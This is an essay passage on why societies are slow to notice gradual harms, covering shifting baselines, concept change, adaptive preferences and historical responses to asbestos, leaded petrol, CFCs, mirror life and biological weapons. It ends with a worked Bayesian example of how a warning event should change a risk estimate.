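Suppose the temperature rises by 0.05°C a year and people compare it with a baseline from four years earlier. They will always perceive a change of 0.2°C, even after 80 years, when the true change is 4°C. If they become alarmed only at a difference of 1°C, they will never become alarmed, so recognition (N) in the timing condition, N + L < R, would never come. Someone with a fixed baseline would be alarmed in year 20. In this model, what people notice depends on how fast things are getting worse, not on how bad they have become.

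Moore and colleagues found a similar result using climate projections. Under a high-emissions scenario, Americans whose expectations shift with the climate would find about a quarter of the years in this century cooler than expected.

Twitter users are not typical of the population, and people may stop posting about something they still notice. The estimates were less precise for hot weather than for cold. The study covers average temperatures, and Moore and colleagues think people may get used to fires and floods less easily. Scientists established that the planet was warming by using thermometers, which have a fixed scale, so the study is a better guide to harms that nobody measures, or that voters have to feel before governments will act.

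### Making a slow change visible

The way a trend is presented also affects how serious people think it is. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told American volunteers about a fictional town with cold winters. Some saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature over 80 years. Others saw a graph of whether its lake had frozen each year, with an equally strong trend. On a scale of 1 to 10, the 387 people who saw the lake graph rated the effect of climate change at 7.5 on average, compared with 6.6 among the 379 who saw the temperature graph. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more than the temperature group did.

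A second experiment, with 392 people, suggested a reason. Both kinds of graph were based on steady change, but 73% of people who saw a lake graph thought there had been a sudden shift, compared with 56% of those who saw a temperature graph. Gradual warming is easy to mistake for ordinary variation between years, while a lake that used to freeze and now seldom does seems to have changed abruptly. Graphs of data from five real lakes produced a similar difference in ratings, 7.8 against 6.7.

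This suggests that a society could make slow changes easier to notice by choosing clear thresholds in advance. For example, a government might announce that it will hold a public review in the first year that AI systems make most of its welfare decisions without a human check. But the extra concern in the experiments came partly from an illusion, and a yes-or-no graph could also make a harmless trend look alarming. The volunteers also saw 80 years of data at once, in a study that took about two minutes. Liu and colleagues did not test whether people living through the change would notice it sooner, or whether greater concern would lead anyone to act.

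### Concepts that widen and narrow

People may stop recognising a harm because their idea of what counts as one has changed. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while students who saw a constant mix did not.

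The effect persisted when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, and when they asked them to be consistent and offered $10 to the five most consistent. It also occurred with more complicated judgements. In a study of 48 students, threatening faces became rare for half of them, and those students began to see neutral faces as threatening. In the last study, 84 students acted as an ethics committee, and those who saw fewer and fewer unethical research proposals began to reject ambiguous ones they would have accepted earlier.

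Levari and colleagues suggest that people may overlook progress because they find new examples of a problem as the old ones disappear. For a slowly worsening trajectory, the opposite case matters more, in which examples become more common. When blue dots became more common, students called fewer of the in-between dots blue. By analogy, as surveillance spread, people might stop applying the word to anything milder than a camera in the home. But the researchers tested increasing prevalence only with dots, and with just 22 students.

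The direction of the effect can depend on feedback. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the experiment online and analysed data from 51 people. When the computer told people after each dot whether they were right, they became less willing to call a dot blue as blue dots became rare. Without feedback, they became more willing, as in the original study. The result with feedback fits earlier airport security research, in which people missed more guns and knives in X-ray images when fewer bags contained them.

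People who look for signs of an existential catastrophe get almost no feedback of this kind, so they might raise more false alarms as ordinary accidents became rarer. Engineers who check the same system every day and nearly always find it safe might learn to dismiss ambiguous signs. These are guesses from experiments with coloured dots and simple shapes. People can reduce both effects by writing down a definition beforehand, but that definition could be out of date. If people come to call more things cruel, they might have become confused, or more sensitive to suffering. Levari and colleagues take no position on whether such changes are good.

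### Seeing the danger and staying put

People sometimes see a danger and do nothing because nobody else seems worried. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had male students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room through a vent. Of 24 students who were alone, 18 (75%) reported the smoke within six minutes. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only three of eight groups. If each student had acted independently with a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, someone would have reported it in about 98% of groups. When the other two people in the room were actors who ignored the smoke, only one student in ten reported it.

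Students in groups also took longer to notice the smoke, probably because people avoid looking around in front of strangers. Those who stayed put often decided that it was steam or came from the air conditioning. Each saw that the others were calm and took this as a sign that there was no danger, although the others might have been calm for the same reason.

Companies and governments could make a similar mistake if each took its rivals' confidence in a technology as evidence that it was safe. The experiment suggests that adding observers does not always make people more likely to recognise a problem. But the students were strangers in an ambiguous situation that lasted a few minutes. A society has years to discuss a slow change, and it has scientists and journalists whose job is to speak up, though the experiment cannot show how often they would fail to do so.

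### When technology changes the standard

In all these studies, the researchers knew the true temperature trend or the colour of the dots. Nobody has an equivalent reference point for values. If people approve of a change because it has altered what they want, better monitoring will not reveal a problem.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster described one way people's standards change with their circumstances. People stop wanting what they cannot have, without deciding to and usually without realising it, like the fox in the fable who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive. He distinguished them from preferences that change because people deliberately train themselves to want less, or because they learn that an option is worse than they had thought.

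Suppose AI replaces most paid work, and thirty years later people say they would hate to have a job. They might have learned that leisure is better, or they might have adapted to having no choice. Elster thought adaptive preferences would tend to reverse if circumstances were reversed, while preferences based on experience of both options would last. A society could therefore offer some people real jobs again and see whether they changed their minds. This test only works if jobs can be brought back, so it would be hardest to do after an irreversible change, when people would need it most.

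Technology can also change people's moral views by giving them new choices. The philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra and his colleagues call this technomoral change. The contraceptive pill, a common example, made it easier to separate sex from having children, and many people came to judge sex outside marriage differently. Someone assessing the pill by the standards of 1960 might have counted this shift in attitudes as damage, but many people today count it as a benefit.

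In 2019 Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek argued that this creates a moral version of the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, people do not know how a technology will change their values, and by the time they know, their values have already changed. As a partial solution, they proposed studying values just as a technology begins to affect them. They did this with Google Glass, glasses with a camera and a small display that early users could buy from 2013. In online discussions, people were already working out what privacy should mean when anyone they met might be filming them.

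This method can reveal a change in values while people still remember the older view. It doesn't show whether the new view is better. Google stopped selling Glass to consumers in 2015, so nobody found out which idea of privacy people would have settled on after living with Glass for decades.

### Futures that people would want

In the worst case, people would be content with a future that had lost most of its potential. In *The Precipice*, Ord called this a "desired dystopia", unlike dystopias that nobody wants or that a small group imposes. One of his examples is a world that never recognises some important form of injustice and so continues it forever. In another, people choose to replace themselves with machines, not realising that the machines cannot feel anything.

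A desired dystopia would have no dissidents to warn people about it. It also wouldn't need the competition that drives Bostrom's evolutionary scenarios or gradual disempowerment, because people could choose it freely and unanimously. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) imagined a completely reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for. He argued that even if everyone agreed on a wish, humanity would face a serious existential risk, because the future that looked best when they chose it might be "dismally" flawed and impossible to correct.

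The genie removes every practical difficulty, so people know what they will get, and nobody disagrees or breaks the agreement. The only remaining danger is that their values are mistaken. Better forecasts or coordination would not help with that, so the example is useful for judging proposals that rely on them.

Bostrom recommends treating uncertainty about values like uncertainty about facts. A cave is unsafe to enter if nobody knows whether a lion lives there, even if it turns out to be empty. Similarly, if people are unsure whether an outcome would be bad but sure that it would not be good, they have a reason to avoid it. Most real changes are harder to judge, because they might also be very good. Banning every change of doubtful value could leave humanity stuck with its present mistakes, which would be another way of reaching Ord's world of permanent injustice.

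### Telling corruption from progress

Anyone who warns that a technology is corrupting people's values needs a standard by which earlier moral progress would not also count as corruption. One test case is American approval of marriage between Black and white people, which Gallup measured at 4% in 1958 and 94% in 2021. Almost everyone now regards this change as progress.

One possible standard is whether earlier people would have approved of a change. Its advantage is that a technology cannot influence people who lived before it. But most Americans in 1958 would have rejected the views of 2021, so by this standard this progress would have counted as corruption. The standard can also fail to detect a desired dystopia, because if earlier people overlooked an injustice, they would see nothing wrong with a future that preserves it.

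Judging a change by whether later people approve of it gives the right answer about mixed marriage, but almost any change that lasted would pass the same test. People would approve of the result whether a technology had corrupted or improved them, so their approval is hardly any evidence of which had happened. Their testimony about facts is still valuable, because they know more about what the change is like to live with. They could report, for instance, that the social breakdown predicted by opponents of mixed marriage never came.

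The most promising standard is whether people would approve on reflection if they knew the relevant facts, had heard the best arguments on each side and were free to disagree. Many opponents of mixed marriage in 1958 relied on false beliefs about biology, and segregation kept them from knowing the people they were judging. Their objections would plausibly have weakened if they had known more. Ord's machines would fail this standard, because people would not choose them if they knew the machines could not feel.

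But nobody can observe what people would think after ideal reflection. Two careful people who start with different values might never agree. Someone also has to decide which facts are relevant, and that decision can bring in the values under dispute. If people get most of their facts and arguments from AI systems, those systems could also shape the reflection that people use to judge them. A long reflection might reduce these problems but could not guarantee the right answer.

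People can still look for partial evidence in how a change came about. Suppose someone spends less and less time with her friends and says she prefers it, then learns that a company designed its chatbot to make her feel this way. If she still prefers it, that is some evidence in favour of the preference. If she feels cheated, the preference probably did not come from anything she had learned. Opponents of a change can also check whether the people who adopted it had a real alternative, and whether those it harmed were able to say so. Acceptance of mixed marriage does well on both checks, since the couples had spoken up for decades and everyone remained free to marry within their own group. These checks are fallible, because people sometimes reach good values for bad reasons.

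### When resistance is only status quo bias

Someone who fears that technology is corrupting people's values may just prefer what is familiar. In 2006, Bostrom and Ord proposed the reversal test as a way to detect this. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad, and that decreasing it would be bad too, they need to explain why the present level is the best. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord's main example was human intelligence. Many people object to raising it with technology, but few would want to lower it.

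Suppose AI makes 30% of a hospital's treatment decisions, and a doctor objects to raising this to 40%. If she would also object to 20%, then under the test she must explain why 30% is better than either. She might answer that the hospital has organised its staff and safety checks around the current division of work, so any change would be costly. Bostrom and Ord accept the costs and risks of transition as legitimate reasons.

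Irreversibility can be another legitimate reason to resist a change. If doctors would lose skills at 40% that they could not regain, the hospital might be right to stay at 30% until it knew more, even though 30% was probably not the ideal level. This would not justify objecting to 20% if the hospital could easily return to 30% later. Her resistance looks like status quo bias if she objects to both changes and can point to no cost, risk or permanent loss.

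Bostrom and Ord also described a double reversal test, which controls for the cost of change. Suppose a pollutant is about to lower everyone's intelligence for some years, and people take a lasting treatment that exactly compensates. When the pollutant disappears, they will become more intelligent than before unless they undo the treatment. Anyone who would keep the treatment apparently thinks the higher level is better, and needs some other reason to oppose raising intelligence to that level today.

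The same reasoning can expose bias in favour of a new technology. Suppose the hospital's doctors call 30% ideal when AI makes 30% of the decisions, and ten years later call 70% ideal when it makes 70%. Their ideal may have changed because they learned that the systems were reliable, or it may only have followed the status quo, as people's idea of normal weather did in the Twitter study. If the hospital went back to 30% for a year and the doctors soon called that ideal again, adaptation would be the better explanation.

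The reversal test works best for quantities that people can increase or decrease, and is less useful for a choice such as whether to replace humanity with machines. It also reveals only status quo bias, and a person without that bias could still have bad values.

### Whether a society could make a safety pact

In a footnote to *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom suggested a way for individuals to protect their values when they alter their own minds. Someone who wanted a new mental ability could first make a "safety pact" that lets agents she trusts undo the change if they believe it has altered her in a way she would not have approved of beforehand. An uploaded mind could give this power, for a set period, to a copy of itself made before the change.

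The copy is well placed to judge the change because it shares the original's values and has not undergone the change itself. It can also compare the two minds directly, which avoids the problem of the shifting baseline. But the pact's standard is the earlier self's approval, so it would prevent moral improvement as well as corruption. If a slave owner made such a pact and later developed more sympathy for others, the copy might reverse the change. The pact would be more useful if the copy could first listen to the changed person's reasons and reflect on them.

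A society cannot copy itself, but some regions could adopt a technology twenty years after the rest. Their people could then judge the early adopters by something close to the old values. The late adopters would need to be reasonably independent, since people who watch the same films and use the same assistants might change along with everyone else. They would also need some power over the early adopters, who might no longer accept their authority. Unlike the person who makes a safety pact, most of the early adopters' children would never have agreed to the arrangement.

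The overseers' power to reverse a technology would also have to last long enough, but not forever. If the technology took fifteen years to change people's values and the power lapsed after ten, the overseers would lose it before they saw anything wrong. If the power were permanent, one generation could impose its morality on all later ones. No legal power could bring back skills or institutions that had disappeared, so somebody would have to preserve them in the meantime.

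Constitutions already give earlier generations some power of this kind, because courts can use them to strike down laws that a present majority supports. In 1967 the US Supreme Court relied on an 1868 amendment guaranteeing equal protection to strike down the remaining state bans on interracial marriage. Gallup found the following year that only 20% of Americans approved of such marriages. The judges were enforcing an old principle, but in a way that most people in both 1868 and 1967 would have rejected.

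Overseers who protect a broad principle can therefore allow more moral progress than overseers who protect existing practices. They also need more discretion to interpret that principle, and a changing society may appoint overseers who share its new values. A more modest pact would let overseers suspend a change and require a new decision after a period of open debate, without letting them reverse it. This would give people a chance to reconsider, but it would not save a society that still wanted a dystopia after doing so.

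## What past technologies show about warnings, delay and reversal

People in 1900 and today would agree that scarred lungs and brain-damaged children are bad. With harms like these, we can study how societies respond to warnings without having to settle whose values are right. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two large collections of such cases. The first, published in 2001, covered 14 hazards, including asbestos, chemicals that damage the ozone layer and mad cow disease, and examined whether people could have acted early enough to prevent the harm.

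In the three cases below, effective action came between 13 years and about a century after the first credible warning. CFCs, the main ozone-depleting chemicals, were once common in refrigerators and spray cans.

| | Asbestos | Leaded petrol | Ozone-depleting chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | 1898: British factory inspectors report harm from the dust | 1922: a chemist warns US health officials about lead dust in busy streets | 1974: Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculate that CFCs could destroy ozone |
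| Strong evidence | 1930 for lung scarring, 1955 for lung cancer, 1960 for mesothelioma | 1965 for widespread contamination, 1979 for damage to children's intelligence at low doses | 1985 for the Antarctic ozone hole, 1987–88 for its cause |
| Effective action | 1999: British ban; 2005: EU-wide ban | 1972: German limits; 1973: US rules to phase lead down | 1987: Montreal Protocol, which governments tightened in 1990 and 1992 |
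| What people have undone | New use has ended in many countries | Lead in American children's blood fell by about 85% between 1976 and 2000 | CFC production has almost stopped, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering |
| What they have not | Existing disease, and asbestos in older buildings | Damage to children already exposed, and lead in soil | Skin cancers from extra ultraviolet light, and CFCs in old equipment |

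Asbestos diseases usually appear decades after a worker first breathes in the fibres, so the industry could grow for a long time before most of its victims fell ill. In 1930 British government investigators reported scarred lungs in about a quarter of the asbestos textile workers they examined. Britain required better dust control from 1931, but only for some processes, and its asbestos imports kept growing for decades. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused mainly by asbestos, still kills more than 2,000 people a year in Britain.

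Governments acted sooner on leaded petrol and ozone-depleting chemicals than on asbestos, but not because the evidence was stronger. Germany and the United States restricted lead in petrol several years before the 1979 study of children's intelligence. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while scientists were still flying aircraft into the ozone hole to establish what caused it. Britain banned asbestos almost seventy years after its own investigators had shown that the dust destroyed workers' lungs.

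### The early warning about leaded petrol

Experts warned about leaded petrol while it was still easy to stop. In *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chapter of the 2013 volume, Needleman and Gee describe how the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service in a 1922 letter. The head of the service then asked General Motors whether it had considered the effects on public health. Thomas Midgley, the company's chief chemist, replied that it had considered them very seriously but had no experimental data. He was still confident that the average street would be almost free of lead.

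In 1924 about a dozen workers at plants making the lead additive for petrol died of lead poisoning, some after severe hallucinations. New York banned leaded petrol, and health officials called a conference in May 1925. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, correctly predicted there that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government became aware of the danger.

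The manufacturer suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. The committee studied 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers in seven months and found no good grounds for a ban. It said research had to continue because widespread use might create very different conditions and slight accumulation of lead might eventually cause disease. The government never funded that research, and industry paid for all studies of the additive for the next forty years.

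In 1925, experts already suspected the right danger from leaded petrol and the technology was not yet entrenched, so neither half of the Collingridge dilemma applied. The main dispute at that year's conference was over the burden of proof. Several health experts wanted the companies to prove that leaded petrol was safe, but the companies insisted that their critics prove it was dangerous. A seven-month study could hardly prove the danger of a poison that accumulates over years.

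Robert Kehoe, the industry's leading toxicologist, later found lead even in workers who did not handle the additive and in farmers in a remote Mexican village. He concluded that this much lead was natural and therefore harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that typical levels were far above natural ones. He and his colleagues studied ancient remains and polar ice, and showed that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. Kehoe's comparison groups had also been contaminated, which hid the effect he was looking for.

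### What made some responses faster

It helps if people can see how a technology does harm. Chemists could identify the reaction by which CFCs destroyed ozone, and satellite maps showed the hole. With leaded petrol, the companies counted deaths and obvious poisonings, so their figures missed children who lost a few IQ points. But a familiar mechanism does not guarantee a quick response. Contrary to the pattern Parson describes in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, governments responded much faster to the newly discovered danger from CFCs than to lead, which a Roman army physician had already described as damaging the mind.

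Substitutes also help, provided that someone powerful wants to use them. Manufacturers could replace CFCs in most spray cans quite easily, and chemical companies developed new refrigerants that they could sell instead. Asbestos had thousands of uses, and no single material could replace it in all of them. A substitute for leaded petrol existed from the start. In 1921 Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting on a fuel blend containing 30% alcohol, and praised it for burning cleanly and without engine knock. Once the company had invested in lead, he and his superior denied that any alternative existed.

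When an industry has only a few producers, governments can regulate it more easily, but the producers can also organise resistance more easily. CFC production was fairly concentrated, and DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. Production of the lead additive for petrol was also concentrated, with a single factory in north-west England making 80% of the world's supply, as Pearce (1996) reported in *Heavy Responsibility*. Yet the additive's makers fought regulation for decades, and Britain, home to Europe's largest additive plant, was slower to regulate it than Germany.

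The producers' incentives therefore mattered more than their number. General Motors sold its share of the additive business in 1962, and in 1970 it announced that it would fit catalytic converters to new cars to meet clean-air rules. Lead ruins converters, so a powerful company that had promoted leaded petrol now needed it to disappear. In the 1980s Germany also wanted catalytic converters, because air pollution was damaging its forests, so it supported a British request for lead-free petrol that a public health campaign had prompted.

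It also matters whether the people harmed can influence the decision. Asbestos mostly injured workers, decades after their employers had profited, and leaded petrol did its greatest damage to small children. Ozone loss threatened everyone, including voters and executives in the countries that made CFCs.

Companies' estimates of the cost of change were unreliable. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that removing lead from petrol would waste 30,000 barrels of oil a day, while an industry newspaper advertisement claimed it would waste a million. In Germany, the eventual cost to the economy seems to have been insignificant. Regulators who believe such forecasts will overestimate how entrenched a technology is.

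### Stopping growth, withdrawal and repair

A society can stop a technology from spreading further without withdrawing it, and can withdraw it without undoing its effects. A pollutant that lasts for decades may keep accumulating even after a large cut in emissions.

Suppose the air contains 2,000 units of a chemical and natural processes remove 2% a year, or 40 units. Factories emit 100 units a year. If emissions stop growing, the amount in the air still increases by 60 units in the next year. If factories halve their emissions, it increases by 10. The amount falls only if they emit less than 40, and if they stop completely, it takes about 35 years to halve. The original Montreal Protocol required rich countries only to halve their production and use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, so governments later had to agree on a full phase-out.

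A UN assessment in 2022 expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Nobody has to replace the lost ozone, because sunlight continually makes more and the chemicals that destroy it slowly break down once people stop releasing them. The Montreal Protocol would have achieved much less if ozone did not renew itself.

Lead in the air and in people's blood also fell quickly. The average American child had 13.7 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in 1976, 3.2 in 1991 and 2.0 in 2000. Ending the sale of leaded petrol protected later children, but lead that has settled in soil will remain there for centuries, and the damage lead does to a child's developing brain is mostly permanent. The Nation (2000) estimated that about 68 million young American children had toxic exposures to lead from petrol between 1927 and 1987.

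Asbestos is harder to withdraw than either, because a ban on new use leaves millions of tonnes in walls, roofs and pipes. Removing it releases fibres unless workers take expensive precautions, and leaving it in place is sometimes safer.

### How many alarms were false

A government that acts on early warnings will sometimes act against a danger that does not exist. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, another chapter of the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that other writers had called false alarms or overreactions. Most of the cases came from a few critics of regulation, including Wildavsky. Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a government had taken measures against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (67–95%), that the risk was not what officials had feared.

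Only four cases met both criteria. Of the rest, Hansen and Tickner classed 28 as real risks and 32 as unresolved. In another 11, nobody had regulated the supposed danger. In seven, the critics had ignored other risks from the same source, and six involved a trade-off between one risk and another.

The four false alarms were all American: warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, official reluctance to allow food irradiation, extra maize planted in 1971 against a blight, and a mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976. Only the first two show governments wrongly restraining a technology, because the others were overreactions to natural diseases.

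The vaccination programme shows how much harm a false alarm can do. After twelve soldiers fell ill and one died, the government decided to vaccinate the whole country. One adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, so that the government could still decide whether to use it. Officials feared that distribution would then take too long. About 40 million people were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December officials had received reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and the disease was more common among people who had been vaccinated.

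Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them should not prevent justified precautions. Their count is good evidence that critics often called a danger imaginary when it was real or still in doubt. It is weaker evidence about warnings in general, because the result depends heavily on the criteria for a false alarm. The false claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism frightened many parents, but it doesn't count because no government restricted the vaccine. Proving that something is harmless is also much harder than leaving the question open.

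If only the 28 real risks and four false alarms are counted, 12.5% of the warnings were false. If all 11 unregulated alarms and all 32 unresolved ones were also false, the figure would be 63%. That is too high, because the unregulated alarms include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. The critics chose these cases because they thought the warnings were mistaken, so even the true proportion for this list would not apply to warnings in general.

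### Cases chosen with hindsight

The agency's own cases have the opposite bias. Hansen and Tickner say that in every case in the 2001 volume, people failed to act on warnings that proved right. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution, but received no suitable ones. The collection can therefore show what tends to happen when a warning is right, but not what share of warnings are right.

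An official in 1925 could not know which warnings would later prove right. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official whom the lead additive's manufacturer was secretly paying, privately agreed that lead was a hazard. But he argued that the same case could be made against "the thousand and one other poisons and hazards" of modern life. His conflict of interest makes him a poor judge of lead, but the difficulty he described was real, because a government that banned all of them would have lost many useful products.

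Hindsight also affects the dates in the table. A historian who knows what asbestos did will search the archives for the first person to report it, and may find a remark that few contemporaries had any reason to notice. The delay of a century therefore overstates how long society as a whole had good reason to act. The selection of cases can also exaggerate failure, because when a company drops a chemical after a worrying laboratory test, there is no disaster for historians to investigate.

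### Research that scientists paused

Technologies that people restrained before wide use help fill this gap. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because they feared that altered microbes might escape and spread disease. The following year, researchers met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety precautions. Most of the work then resumed, and the feared disasters did not happen.

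Parson thinks such research is easier to control than a technology already on sale, because governments provide much of the money and can attach conditions, and because the scientists belong to small networks where they can discuss the danger. But he says the researchers may have either assessed the risk well or taken a dangerous step and been lucky.

Restraint that relies on funding is also easy to reverse. In 2014, the US government stopped funding some experiments that make viruses more dangerous. It allowed them again under review in 2017 and suspended them again in 2025. That flexibility is useful if the fear was mistaken, but this kind of restraint cannot guarantee that nobody will take an irreversible step.

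### The warning about mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse. Nobody has made one, although chemists have made mirror versions of some of the necessary parts.

On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists called in the journal *Science* for a halt to efforts to create mirror bacteria, and backed this with a 299-page technical report. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, they included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. Some of them had been pursuing this goal themselves. Adamala and Glass write in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they began working on a mirror cell in about 2018. They now want such work to stop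 unless compelling evidence shows that the risks are acceptable.

Immune systems, predators and the viruses that infect bacteria all recognise their targets by the shapes of molecules, and a mirror bacterium's molecules would have the wrong shapes. The bacterium might therefore infect people, animals and plants without provoking an effective immune response, and multiply in soil and water with few natural enemies. Most existing antibiotics would probably not work against it. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that chemists could make mirror antibiotics, but these would be much less effective without help from a patient's immune system. It would also be impossible to treat every wild plant and animal.

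This is why the scientists regarded a release as irreversible. CFCs break down, and lead stops accumulating once people stop using it, but mirror bacteria that found enough food would multiply. It is uncertain whether they would find enough, because they could not digest many ordinary nutrients and might starve or lose out to natural bacteria. Nobody can settle the question by experiment without first creating the organism.

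Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that prevention has to come before the first mirror organism exists. They expect few reliable early signs of danger, and containment might become impossible with the first successful experiment. Under the timing condition, N + L < R, people can't wait for harm to appear, because R may come first. They have to recognise the danger from theory alone, as the 38 scientists tried to do.

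Scientists thought in 2024 that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. But in 2026, researchers in Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell of ordinary handedness that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that sufficiently powerful AI could considerably shorten the time needed to create mirror bacteria.

### What institutions decided in 2025 and 2026

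In 2025, participants at a conference marking fifty years since Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. In October, Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders, which could lead to laws.

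In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks of mirror organisms "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to develop rules. The firmest decision came in July, when the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms. A scientist who fails to recognise and report prohibited research can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

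The policy has large gaps. Stopping privately funded work would require further legislation. The policy also allows scientists to use computers to design new biological agents, unless the work involves certain foreign countries, institutions or people. No binding international ban exists.

Scientists also disagree about how early to stop. Mirror molecules make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid. Banning the whole field would stop work on such medicines, but banning only the final organism would let researchers perfect almost every step towards it. An early limit will become harder to impose as more companies adopt the techniques. The Straits Times article suggests increasing scrutiny as research begins to combine the parts needed for the organism.

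Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* gives five reasons why the scientists' restraint has held. They agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, the field was small, no commercial money had gone into creating the organism, no country had committed to creating it first, and the pioneers were willing to stop. These reasons are plausible, but nobody has yet had to give up a success that was within reach, because nobody could have built a mirror bacterium in the two years since the warning.

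If the warning about mirror life is wrong, people may never find out, and by Hansen and Tickner's criteria the case would probably never be resolved. This uncertainty is easier to accept than it would be for most technologies, because a mirror organism would have few known benefits beyond the scientific achievement, and researchers can pursue the useful molecules without it.

### Weapons programmes that continued in secret

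Conditions were much less favourable for ending biological weapons programmes. The United States renounced the weapons in 1969, and a 1972 convention, in force from 1975, banned member countries from developing, producing or stockpiling them. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention, then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. South Africa ran a covert programme in the 1980s after joining the convention. Iraq, which had signed the convention but did not ratify it until 1991, also ran one in the 1980s.

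These governments had been warned that the weapons were dangerous, but they wanted them for that reason. They also feared that rivals might have them. The convention provided no inspectors, and much of the equipment for growing deadly bacteria is also used to make vaccines. Soviet scientists with doubts could not discuss them openly in the way the mirror-life researchers did.

Even an accident did not end the secrecy. In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The leak was a serious warning, but officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign governments that suspected the truth could not inspect the site. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. By then, a senior scientist from the programme had defected to Britain and described it.

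The convention still discouraged countries from building such weapons openly, and most appear not to have built them at all. But it could not ensure that every country stopped, which would be essential if a single organism could cause a global catastrophe.

Mirror life could lose its favourable conditions if a government came to see it as a controllable weapon. Kalra and colleagues therefore advise the United States to promise never to develop it, even if it suspects others are doing so, and to work openly with China and other scientific powers. They regard secrecy as destabilising. Openly sharing an assessment that the organism would endanger its maker could remove much of the military motive, but it would not deter someone who wanted to cause indiscriminate harm.

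### How far these cases apply to existential risk

Asbestos and leaded petrol did terrible damage, but societies survived decades of delay and could then learn from it. A fifty-year delay would be fatal if the harm became irreversible after twenty. The fastest past responses are therefore more informative than the average one, and even the 13 years it took to reach the Montreal Protocol could be too long for a technology that advances quickly.

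Most of these harms were also measurable. Kehoe and Patterson disagreed about lead, but Patterson could analyse ice that formed before industry existed, and later researchers could compare the lead in children's teeth with their test scores. Nobody has a comparable record that could settle an argument about a gradual loss of human influence. For mirror life, the decisive measurement would require creating the organisms that pose the danger.

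Giving up the technologies in the table seldom meant giving up a decisive military or economic advantage. Leaded fuel came closest to being an exception. A German memorandum found after the Second World War stated that the country's methods of warfare would have been impossible without the lead additive. But by the 1970s a country could stop using leaded fuel in cars without becoming vulnerable to countries that kept it, and its children benefited whatever other countries did. A country that gives up a decisive weapon, or a technology that makes its rivals much richer, may be safe only if its rivals give it up too.

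## What a warning is worth in an estimate of existential risk

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had only theory to go on. People usually also have some experience of a technology, such as an accident or twenty years without one, and have to decide how much that experience should change their minds. This depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not.

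### How far one warning moves an estimate

Suppose people initially think a technology has a 10% chance of being on a harmful course. The chance of a warning event (an incident short of catastrophe) in the next ten years is 60% if the technology is on that course and 20% if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 20, or 3.

Among 1,000 technologies like this one, about 100 would be on a harmful course, and 60 of those would produce a warning. Another 180 of the 900 safe ones would produce a false alarm. So 60 of the 240 warnings would be genuine, and a warning should raise the estimate from 10% to 25%. The other 760 technologies would produce no warning, but 40 of them would be harmful, so ten years without a warning should lower the estimate only to about 5%.

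The calculation is quicker with odds:

**odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio**

A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 9, which is 25%.

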